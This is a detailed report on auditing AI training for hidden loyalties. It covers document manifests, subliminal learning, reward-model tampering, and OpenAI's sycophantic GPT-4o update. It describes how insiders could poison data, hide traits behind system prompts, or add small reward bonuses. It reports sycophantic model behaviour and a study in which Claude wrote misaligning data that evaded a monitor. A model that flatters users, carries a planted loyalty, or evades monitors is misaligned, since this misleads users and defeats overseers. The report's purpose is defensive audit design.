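A company that adds data during a run must also show that it removed nothing from the earlier record. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes how public logs of website certificates use Merkle trees to prove that each new version contains everything in the previous one. Carlini and colleagues suggest similar logs for datasets, partly so that a compromised publisher can't give different lists to different people.

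### What an entry should record

A usable entry follows a document from its source to the point where the model trained on it.

| Field | What an insider could hide without it |
|---|---|
| Raw source and retrieval time | Text written inside the company and passed off as a web page, or a batch that arrived from one person in one afternoon |
| Hash of the raw item | A replacement made between download and processing |
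| Each filter or rewrite, with its code version | A cleaning step that adds a sentence to genuine pages |
| Hash of the final tokenised item | A change made after the last recorded step, or an altered tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) |
| Mixing weight, meaning how heavily training samples the item's source | Extra emphasis on a small source that favours the principal |
| Number of repetitions | A handful of documents shown to the model hundreds of times |
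| Position in training order | Documents held back until the end, when little clean training remains to weaken their effect |

The source is the easiest thing for an insider to falsify, for instance by writing a document and attributing it to a website that no longer exists. An auditor could look for the page in a public web archive, though archives miss many pages and may hold a different version. Having the crawler automatically log each retrieval to storage that nobody can overwrite would be safer. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of logging for training data generally.

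The fields also have to be bound together, or someone could attach a genuine hash to a false history. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) binds them for labelled sound recordings by computing each document-level hash in its Merkle tree from the recording's identifier, its label, the hash of the raw file and the hash of the processed version. Changing any of these changes the root, and the training program then will not start. *Atlas* (2025) links processing steps similarly. Each step has a signed record that includes the hash of the previous record, so deleting a step from the middle would break the chain.

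The mixing weight records the plan and the repetitions record what happened, so an auditor can compare the two. If the plan was for the model to see a source twice but one of its documents appears 40 times, the auditor can ask why. Recording position need not take up much space. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for verifying training runs, fixes the random seeds and data order before training begins, so that a checker can work out which items belong in each batch. A company could do the same and record individual positions only where the run departed from the plan.

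### Rejected documents and the filters themselves

An insider can also shape a model by leaving documents out. Someone who wanted a model to favor a particular executive could adjust a quality filter to discard articles critical of that executive. Every remaining document would be genuine, and every manifest entry would be accurate. The auditor could find the gap only if the manifest also listed the rejected documents and named the filter that removed each one.

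The declaration must therefore include the filters and their thresholds. Graf and colleagues used a typical set of filters. It combined fixed rules on length and repetition, a language detector, and a trained quality classifier with a different threshold for each topic. Raising the threshold for political news alone would change the political text the model is trained on without changing the code. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could replace a filter with a less accurate one or poison the filter's training data. A trained filter therefore needs its own manifest.

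Filters are easier to audit than training because the same filter, run on the same text with the same settings, should normally give the same result. An auditor with the raw text could rerun the whole pipeline and compare the final hashes. This would expose even one wrongly removed document, which a random sample would almost certainly miss. Rerunning works less well when a language model rewrites the text, since its output can vary between runs.

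Declaring filters creates a security risk. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep the filtering rules secret from would-be poisoners and to split the work so that no single employee understands the whole pipeline, though they admit that this may produce worse filters. An auditor has to see the complete pipeline, which makes the auditor another person an attacker might recruit.

### Deletion requests

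Privacy and copyright law can oblige a company to delete documents that the manifest lists. In December 2023, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion images, contained 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and, according to its announcement of a cleaned version (LAION, 2024), matched it against lists that included 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations. It could do this because it had computed hashes of its images in 2023, after the work by Carlini and colleagues. LAION removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported for containing private information about children, although it could confirm this for only some of them.

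Anyone with an older copy could compare it with the new list and delete the items that were no longer there. But cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that one such model remained easy to obtain until the week of the announcement. A manifest would at least show which models had been trained on the deleted items.

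A company can delete a document and keep its hash in the manifest. The Merkle root still checks out, because the calculation needs only the hash. If the text was very short, such as a phone number, someone could recover it by hashing every possibility. Mixing a random secret into each hash prevents this, and the company can destroy the secret along with the text. The remaining hash would then be meaningless, though some regulators may not count this as full erasure.

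An insider could also use deletion to destroy evidence. Someone who planted 250 documents could file a privacy complaint about them after training. The entry should keep the date of the deletion, the reason, and the names of those who requested and approved it, with personal details visible only to the auditor. Where the law allows time, the auditor could examine the documents before they are deleted. LAION's removals show that legitimate deletions are common and often made out of caution, so a large number of deletions would be weak evidence of tampering on its own. A cluster of deletions from one source just before an audit would be stronger evidence.

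### Licences, near-copies and storage

A publisher's contract may forbid the company to show licensed articles to third parties, and users may have agreed to let their conversations be used for training but not read by outsiders. The manifest can still list a hash for each item and the licence or consent terms that cover it. But to judge the content, someone independent has to read or search it, probably inside the company. New contracts could allow this, but old ones may prevent any auditor from examining part of the data.

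Near-duplicates make the count of repetitions less reliable. Changing a comma gives a document a new hash, so an insider could include 200 slightly different versions of one article and the manifest would list each once. Developers already run programs that group similar documents to remove copies. Recording each document's group alongside its hash would expose the 200 versions. Recording which copy the program kept would also help, since an insider could arrange for the altered one to survive.

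Storage is a fairly small problem. At around 200 bytes per entry, a manifest of 15 billion documents would take up 3 terabytes, about 5 per cent of the size of the text. If only 5.5 per cent of documents survived filtering, as in the simulation by Graf and colleagues, there would also be about 260 billion rejected documents. A hash and a filter code for each would fill roughly 10 terabytes, but keeping their text would take about 1,000 terabytes. A company might rely on public crawl archives for some of that text. The records also grow with every processing step, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) notes of its own system, so entries should point to a shared description of each step instead of repeating it.

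The main drawback for researchers is that they can no longer edit a dataset in place, because each change has to create a new version. Software that does this automatically already exists, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) cites a system that tracks datasets, annotations and the people who made them while the data keeps changing. A team could try any number of mixtures and attach a full manifest only to data used in a declared run.

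### What current standards leave out

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for signing models. A signature file lists every file in a bundle with its hash, and one digital signature covers the whole list. The bundle can include datasets as well as weights and configuration files. Anyone who downloads the model can confirm that the files haven't changed since they were signed. This protects against someone swapping files on the way to the customer, but the signature will still be valid if an executive who planted a loyalty in the model can order the signing.

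Bills of materials, machine-readable lists of a product's components, describe what went into the model. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with ordinary software and now also cover AI. SPDX 3.0 has a dataset profile with fields for size, collection method and preprocessing, but the last two are free text. CycloneDX lets a developer name a model's datasets and describe their contents and governance. Neither format has a dedicated field for how often a document appeared in training, when it appeared, or what the filters rejected.

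Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose combining these tools. Before a model enters a trusted system, a program would check signed claims about its datasets, code, software environment, random seeds and training logs, then admit, quarantine or block the model. They observe that existing frameworks for software integrity largely leave out where training data came from. Their list adds dataset versions, hashes and sampling policies, but it covers only whole datasets and would not identify 250 documents inside one. They have not yet tested the design.

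Without waiting for updated standards, a company could write a document-level manifest in its own format and sign it together with the weights, because OpenSSF's format can cover dataset files.

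## Training data written by other models: the subliminal learning experiments

Developers now train models on a lot of text that other models wrote. A manifest can list each synthetic document with its hash and source, but an auditor who reads the document may still be unable to tell what a model will learn from it. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model (the student) trained on text written by another model (the teacher) can pick up the teacher's traits even when the text has nothing to do with them.

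### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model in a system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any answers that referred to the trait and used the rest to fine-tune a student, which was the same model without the owl prompt. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Computer code also transmitted preferences, though the strength of the effect varied by animal.

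The team found the same effect with a more worrying trait, misalignment. They fine-tuned a teacher until it was broadly misaligned, then had it write number lists. Students trained on those lists became misaligned, even though the team had first removed numbers with negative associations. Students also became misaligned when trained on step-by-step mathematical reasoning written by a misaligned teacher.

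Further tests suggested that the lists contained no readable message. Language models acting as judges couldn't identify the trait, and neither could a student that had hundreds or thousands of the lists in its prompt instead of its training data. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, and so did using a different model as the student. Draganov, Dur and colleagues note in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that the effect fell almost to zero when Cloud and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

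### Why shared starting weights matter

A short calculation gives one reason why the teacher and student might need the same starting weights. Suppose the teacher's trait came from a small change d to those weights. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about Jd, where J is a table showing how much each output moves when each weight moves. The student starts from the original weights and takes one small step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If training measures the gap by squared error, that step is

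s = η JᵀJd

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the student's step by the teacher's change shows whether the two point in similar directions:

d · s = η |Jd|²

The result is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. Whatever the input, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it some way towards that change. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different. The calculation covers only one small step by a student that sees the teacher's exact outputs. Real students see sampled text and take thousands of steps, so the trait may be too weak to notice.

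Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the signal depends on meaning. A model that loves cats might, for instance, write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model with 8 billion, whereas the noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaning. They conclude that a trait probably alters the teacher's choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights, which a copy of the model shares. They tried only one form of the noise test, on two small models and usually eight animals, and don't claim that noise is the whole explanation.

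The student may also acquire something other than the teacher's exact trait. *Subliminal Learning* measured whether the student of an owl-loving teacher came to love owls. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that in tests with 30 colour preferences, students often shifted towards related colours as well. An auditor who tests a student only for the trait they suspect in the teacher could miss such a change.

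### Faithful paraphrases and fragile effects

Number lists make up little of a real training set, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary English. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They trained one student model per animal on the remaining paraphrases, and a comparison student on paraphrases GPT-4.1 nano wrote without the animal prompt. The preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher in the dolphin student than in the comparison student, and the preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher in the eagle student. The preferences for elephants and wolves rose by less than 3 points each, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

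The teacher that preferred dolphins then paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A company therefore can't rely on text expressing the opposite view to balance a suspect teacher's data, at least if the same teacher rewrites that text.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect reliably transmits traits. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. This matters because a large company can afford to train all the weights of its main model. But Nief and colleagues studied small open models, whereas Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably through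 OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. The open-model results also conflict. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe, who used three times as many examples and different settings, pushed some preferences in a Llama 3.1 model close to 100 per cent.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait usually faded when the system prompt changed between training and testing. One Qwen model named the wolf 8.9 per cent of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4 per cent of the time under its training prompt, but only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. They see this as fragility, but an insider could also use it to hide a trait. When they trained the student under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, it named the wolf 97.9 per cent of the time under that prompt and 0.9 per cent under Qwen's usual prompt.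 A tester without the exact system prompt that customers get could miss such a trait entirely.

### Between model families

Draganov and colleagues, who had secret loyalties in mind, found that students can inherit traits from teachers in other model families, so a company can't protect itself just by using such teachers. Their teachers answered ordinary instructions while under a hidden prompt to favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The team filtered out answers that hinted at the target, then trained students from several families on the rest. The preference passed to the student in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. Students trained on similar data from a teacher without the hidden prompt almost never named the target.

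The team then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, including a control that discarded a random tenth of it. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, after training on data from a Gemma teacher, named the target when asked for its favourite.

| Target | Random tenth removed | AI judge that knew the target and method | Every answer paraphrased by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
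| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge flagged only 2.3 per cent of the pro-Reagan examples and at most 5.8 per cent for any target. Paraphrasing helped more, but it brought the transfer close to zero for only one of the four targets, Stalin. The team also trained a classifier on samples of the poisoned data, which no real defender would have. In a smaller student, it stopped the transfer for Stalin but not for the other targets.

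In a further test with 30 public figures as targets, students named a large share of the figures as favourites more often, and this held for more figures in larger students. This is closer to loyalty to a chief executive, though naming a favourite is very different from secretly acting for someone. The team did not test reinforcement learning or formally ask human reviewers to look for the poison, and their method produces only short answers. They tentatively suggest that the effect transfers between model families because models may learn similar associations between wording and subjects from shared pretraining text.

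Souly and colleagues had found that the number of poisoned documents determines whether a backdoor takes hold, but in Phantom Transfer the poisoned share of the dataset mattered. Using 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 in a set of 10,000. This favours the defender, because a few hundred answers from a biased teacher in a large mixture would probably do little. However, a company often has one teacher write all the data for a training stage, which makes that teacher's share 100 per cent.

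Auditing student models after training gave mixed results. Direct questioning raised suspicion in every test of a pro-Reagan model, but also in 30 per cent of tests of a clean model. It was much less effective on students whose preference appeared only after a trigger.

A model can also plant a trait deliberately. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model yet pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, and such monitors are only one of Anthropic's defences. But an insider who runs the data pipeline could also practise against the monitor.

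### What a hash of synthetic data leaves out

Suppose a company holds two files containing only lists of numbers. The same ordinary model wrote both, but it wrote one under a prompt to favour the chief executive. The company can hash either file and declare it as synthetic numerical data. The hash proves which file the company used, but an auditor also needs to know how that file was made.

The declaration should start with a hash of the teacher's weights, and the company should keep the weights so that auditors can test the teacher. Gisler and colleagues suggest that testing the teacher may still work when inspecting its data fails. But in most of these experiments, the weights were ordinary and the preference came from the prompt, so the declaration also needs to include every prompt in full, including system prompts.

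The declaration has to identify the code that ran the teacher, as well as the teacher's weights and prompts. Hadley and Gultepe gave some teachers a preference through steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. Steering leaves the weights file and the prompt unchanged, but students of the steered teachers still acquired the preference and reproduced the same internal change at the same layer of the network.

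Sampling settings also affect how well a preference is transmitted. A model chooses each token partly at random, and its temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely ones. Nief and colleagues found that the best temperature for transmitting a preference differed between animals, and that the random seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the seed used in training. An insider could generate many versions of a dataset under innocent-looking settings, train a small student on each and keep the version that worked best. The declaration would have to record the discarded versions to make this visible.

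The same problem arises when a company selects data instead of generating it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that scores existing preference data by how well it agrees with a prompted teacher, then keeps the best matches. The teacher writes none of the data, so a manifest could list the correct source of every example without mentioning the teacher. The declaration has to state the selection rule, the model and prompt used to apply it, and the pool of data it was applied to. If a company samples 16 answers to each problem and trains on one, the auditor needs access to the other 15. The company could store the seeds and regenerate those answers when an auditor asks.

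With all this recorded, an auditor can have the declared teacher regenerate a random sample of the data and compare the result with the original. This takes much less compute than repeating a training run because it only involves running a finished model. Small numerical differences between machines can change an answer partway through, so the auditor should expect some mismatches, and more of them if the original teacher had an undeclared prompt.

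How much extra work this makes for researchers depends on how they generate data. If they send every request through one internal service, the service can log the weights, prompt, settings and seed automatically. Researchers who call an outside model from a notebook and pick out the answers they like would have to change how they work, or keep that data out of any declared run.

### A family tree of models

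Recording the teacher raises the same questions about the teacher's own training. If someone planted a loyalty in the teacher, the student's declaration could be accurate in every detail and the student could still inherit it. The auditor then needs the teacher's declaration, and those of the models that taught the teacher. An invented example with three generations might look like this:

```
N: the model that the company declares in 2027
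├── M: the company's 2026 model, which wrote N's reasoning examples
│   ├── L: the company's 2024 model, which wrote M's demonstrations
│   └── X: another company's model, which wrote M's tool-use examples
└── Y: a small university model, which rephrased web pages for N
    └── (no teachers: Y trained from scratch on text from before 2020)
```

Trees like this can grow quickly. If every model had three teachers, five generations would include 121 models, though in practice the same few models would probably appear many times. For each model, a complete tree would also show the model whose weights it started from, any models merged into it, and any AI graders that supplied scores instead of text for its training.

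The branch ends at L because the company kept no declaration in 2024. If the company still has L's weights, it can test L thoroughly, but in earlier experiments, testing a finished model proved to be weak protection. L is also the most worrying place for the branch to end, because M and N may descend from the same weights as L, and transfer is most consistent between models that share an origin. The company could replace the demonstrations that L wrote and retrain M without them, but this would be expensive. Otherwise, the attestation for N should name L as an ancestor that nobody has checked.

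X is available only through its owner's interface. The company can log what it sent, what came back, the date and the advertised version, but it can't hash X's weights or see instructions that the owner adds. The owner could also replace the model without changing its name. A signed statement from the owner identifying the weights behind each answer would help, although the auditor would have to take another company's word for it. Going by the original experiments, X's separate origin might have been enough protection, but Phantom Transfer shows that it only lowers the risk.

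Y is the best place to stop. It has its own starting weights, its makers have no obvious link to the company, and its training text predates widespread chatbot use. But models that old or small are often poor teachers, and a capable recent one would almost certainly have trained on web pages that other models wrote. Nobody recorded which models those were, so no auditor can trace the full tree of a recent model. However, their text is mixed with a great deal of other text, which probably weakens any trait it carries.

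### The compiler that hid its own corruption

Software engineers have dealt with a similar regress. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into an executable that a computer can run. The compiler for the C programming language is itself written in C, so engineers use an existing compiler to build each new version. Thompson (1984) explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how an attacker could exploit this.

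Thompson first altered the compiler's source so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it made that program accept an extra password that he knew. Anyone who read the source would have noticed, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He built this compiler once, installed it and deleted the alterations from the source. From then on, every compiler built from the clean source still contained both alterations. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they did not write entirely themselves.

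When one model is trained on another's output, the teacher corresponds to the old compiler, the declared data and training code to the source, and the student's weights to the new executable. An auditor who reads only the student's data can miss what the teacher passed on, just as someone who reads only the clean source can miss what the old compiler inserted.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to detect Thompson's attack with a second, unrelated compiler. To check compiler A, which was supposedly built by an earlier compiler P, an engineer takes three steps:

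1. Compile P's source with the unrelated compiler, T. The result has different bits from the original P but should behave in the same way, because the source defines what P must do.
2. Use that result to compile A's source.
3. Compare the output with the existing copy of A, bit by bit.

If the two match, A corresponds to its source and has inherited nothing hidden from its ancestors. T can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. Wheeler proved the method correct under stated assumptions and applied it to four compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted. A match doesn't show that the source is free of malicious code, so someone still has to read it.

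The method works for compilers because a compiler's source determines what the compiler should produce from a given input, so an honest replacement for P gives an identical A. Training data doesn't determine a model's output in this way. If an auditor rebuilt teacher M from its declared data with a different set of helper models, the new M would write different examples, and a student trained on them would have different weights from N. This would happen even if everyone had been honest, so the auditor couldn't conclude anything from the mismatch.

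Training data is also harder to review than a compiler's source code, because nobody can read trillions of tokens, and a trait passed on through lists of numbers may not be visible to a reader at all. A counterpart to T is harder to find too. A slow, simple compiler is enough for Wheeler's test, but a replacement teacher model has to be nearly as capable as the original, and the few models that qualify may share ancestors with it.

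Thompson's compiler copied its alterations exactly every time, but in the experiments with models, traits reached some students strongly, others weakly and others not at all. This unreliability helps the defender, because an insider who relied on accidental inheritance would have to check each generation and perhaps plant the loyalty again, which creates more chances to get caught. A capable model that was already loyal might do the checking and replanting itself.

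An auditor could still make a looser comparison by training one student on M's examples and another on an independent model's answers to the same questions. The students would differ for many harmless reasons, so the auditor would have to look for differences that favour a particular person. Comparing N's internal activity before and after it trained on M's examples may be more informative. Hadley and Gultepe cite work by Minder and colleagues in which such a comparison revealed what a subliminally trained student had learned. This method requires the company to save a checkpoint before and after each stage that uses a teacher's data.

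Wheeler's practical advice applies to models more directly than the proof does. Wheeler recommends repeating the original build before testing for an attack, to see whether it gives the same result. It often didn't, because organisations had not recorded enough about how they built their software. With GCC, a widely used compiler, a long search showed that the build process reused part of an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it as documented. An AI company that tried to regenerate a teacher model's data from its own records might well find similar gaps, most of them innocent.

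Wheeler also warns of attacks that appear in only one version. If an attacker adds malicious source to version 2 of a compiler and removes it from version 3, the corruption remains if version 2 built version 3. Likewise, an insider could use a loyal teacher for one generation and then retire it. Checking each model before it teaches another would close this gap. For teachers already retired, the company should keep the weights and generation logs for as long as any descendant is in use. Storing the weights of 20 teachers the size of the largest K2 model would take about 15 terabytes.

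## Reward models, AI graders and constitutions: the GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

A teacher model influences its student through text that a manifest can list. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and scores determine which ones it learns to repeat. Anyone who changes the scores can change the model without adding a document to any dataset. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT.

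### An update that pleased too much

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

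During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates each answer on several weighted reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish the signals' weights.

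Some invented numbers show how a modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.70, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.60 and 0.90. If w is the weight on the thumbs signal, the combined score is

score = (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs

At w = 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.74. Raising w to 0.3 reverses the scores, so training now favours the other answer, though the model could already write both. An auditor who read all the data behind the thumbs signal would find ordinary conversations and sincere approval.

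Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same feedback that the new reward signal used.

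By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to let behaviour problems block future releases even when the metrics look good. Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, but an insider could deliberately propose a similar change and defend it with similar test results.

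### How comparisons become a score

A developer can't ask a person to rate every answer in a training run, so it trains a reward model to predict the ratings. Anthropic describes the usual starting point, in which paid workers see two outputs from a model and choose the better one. The reward model, often a language model adapted to produce a single number, then learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. The standard formula turns the two scores, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a person prefers A:

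P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Two reward models may spread their scores over very different ranges, so a declared weight of 0.2 on one of them means little unless the company also declares how it rescales the scores before adding them up.

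The reward model learns the labellers' habits along with their judgment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers. An insider could add a quirk deliberately by reversing some of the labels that record which of two answers the labeller preferred, leaving the answers themselves unchanged. If the answers were close in quality, the reversed label would look defensible to an auditor. The auditor would learn more by having other people relabel a sample than by inspecting labels individually, and could then check whether the disagreements favour a particular person or cluster in work from one supplier. The instructions to labellers need the same scrutiny, because an executive could influence thousands of honest workers by adding one sentence.

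Thumbs-up data is harder to trace because it comes from the public. Someone with many fake accounts could approve every answer that praised the principal. Recording a pseudonymous account number and a time for each vote would let an auditor look for such a pattern without learning who the users are.

### A 2 per cent bonus

An AI grader scores the model's answer using the user's request and written instructions such as "give a higher score to answers that present both sides fairly", so it doesn't need people to compare answers. This method is cheap and the instructions are easy to change, which helps researchers but also helps insiders who want to tamper with the training.

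Suppose a user asks about two proposals for regulating AI companies, one of which the developer's chief executive supports. The model writes an even-handed answer and another that leans towards the executive's proposal. Someone has added a 2 per cent bonus for answers that favour the executive.

| | Weight | Even-handed answer | Answer favouring the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
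| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| User approval | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted total | | 0.830 | 0.820 |
| Total with the bonus | | 0.830 | 0.836 |

The bonus adds only 0.016, but it changes which answer scores higher. If the company uses the scores to make preference data, the data will record the favourable answer as the better one without showing how close the scores were. Reinforcement learning can magnify the difference too. A common method subtracts the average score of a group of answers from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two answers, the results are always +1 and −1, however small the gap, so here the bonus would reverse the direction of training. In a larger group with more varied scores, it would have less effect.

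The bonus changes the result only when the two answers score almost equally, and in those cases either answer is defensible. If the even-handed answer's lead before the bonus varied uniformly between −0.1 and +0.1, the favourable answer would win about 58 per cent of the time instead of 50. Someone reading individual results probably wouldn't notice the difference.

An auditor with access to the scoring system could find the bonus much more easily. They could take one answer, replace the executive's name and proposal with a rival's, and score both versions. If the grader's scores are consistent, a fixed bonus would show up in the first pair. If they vary, the auditor would need to average many pairs. Checking 100 possible principals also takes less work here than in the finished model, because the auditor scores short texts instead of holding whole conversations. But this test could still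 miss a bonus that applies only under a rare condition.

### How goblins spread from one personality

OpenAI later traced a rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" to a reward signal of this kind. Use of the word rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that a reward signal meant to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

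To find the signal responsible, investigators compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy signal tended to score the outputs with those words higher. This comparison is possible only if a company keeps the outputs and can recover the score each signal gave them. Combined totals would not have shown which signal was responsible.

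OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company suspects that reusing the model's outputs helped the habit spread, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

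A declaration that this reward "applies only to the Nerdy personality" would have been accurate but misleading. An auditor also has to look for the reward's effects elsewhere, including in later models trained on the outputs. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, and users complained about them. A reward that taught a model to slightly favour one executive in close judgments would be harder to detect, because there would be no single word to search for.

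### From a constitution to a training signal

Companies also use model specifications, such as Claude's Constitution, to produce training data. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges outputs against a list of principles, and its judgments replace some of the human comparisons. Anthropic's 2023 list drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. In a lecture, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes that list as a training input, not a statement of how the final model behaves. He says the data-generation process samples principles from it.

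In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Anthropic describes one version of the process. Claude writes messages relevant to a desired character trait, such as questions about values. It then reads a description of the trait, writes several answers to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic trains a preference model, another name for a reward model, on the rankings. People write and adjust the traits, but Claude produces all the messages, answers and rankings.

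In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic says it uses the document at various stages of training. Claude uses it to write material that helps future models understand the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, and answers that reflect its values, and also to rank possible answers. A model can therefore be trained both to imitate text based on the constitution and to score well against it. In separate experiments, Anthropic has trained models on synthetic stories and documents that discuss who Claude is.

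In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list inserting hidden loyalties or backdoors into AI systems among illegitimate ways to gain power. Under the constitution, if people inside Anthropic try to bypass its official process for deciding how to train Claude, Claude should no longer treat their instructions as legitimate. They also mention internal mechanisms meant to stop the official process from training Claude in harmful ways, and hope to make it easier for outsiders to trust the company's conduct.

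Publishing the constitution helps outsiders tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour, but it doesn't let them check what happened in training. Without changing the constitution, someone could add "prefer answers that show respect for the company's leadership" to the prompt Claude uses to rank answers. Claude might object, but it would have little reason to suspect manipulation if it saw only one harmless-looking pair at a time. The constitution also allows for more specific guidelines, and it doesn't fully cover some of Anthropic's specialised models. A declaration must therefore include the exact version of the constitution, any additional guidelines, and every prompt used to produce examples or rankings from them.

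### What the company has to declare

Each part of the reward needs its own record, and each record gives the auditor something to test.

| Part of the reward | What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Both answers, the label, its supplier and date, and the labelling instructions | Relabel a sample and look for one-sided disagreements |
| Reward model | Hashes of its weights and training data, with the weights kept for testing | Swap names in answers and compare the scores |
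| AI grader | The model, its complete prompt and sampling settings, and the code that reads its score | Rerun it on stored answers |
| Combination | The weight on each signal, any rescaling, and the conditions under which each applies | Recalculate the totals from the separate scores |
| Penalties | Deductions for things such as length, refusals, or drifting too far from the starting model | Check whether some topics or people escape them |
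| Changes during the run | The training step, the old and new values, the reason and the approver | Compare the model's behaviour before and after |

The declaration must record exactly when the reward configuration changes during a run. An insider could add a reward bonus for the last 500 steps and then restore the original file, so hashes taken only at the start and end would match. The training program should log the configuration's hash each time it loads one, and save a checkpoint before and after any change.

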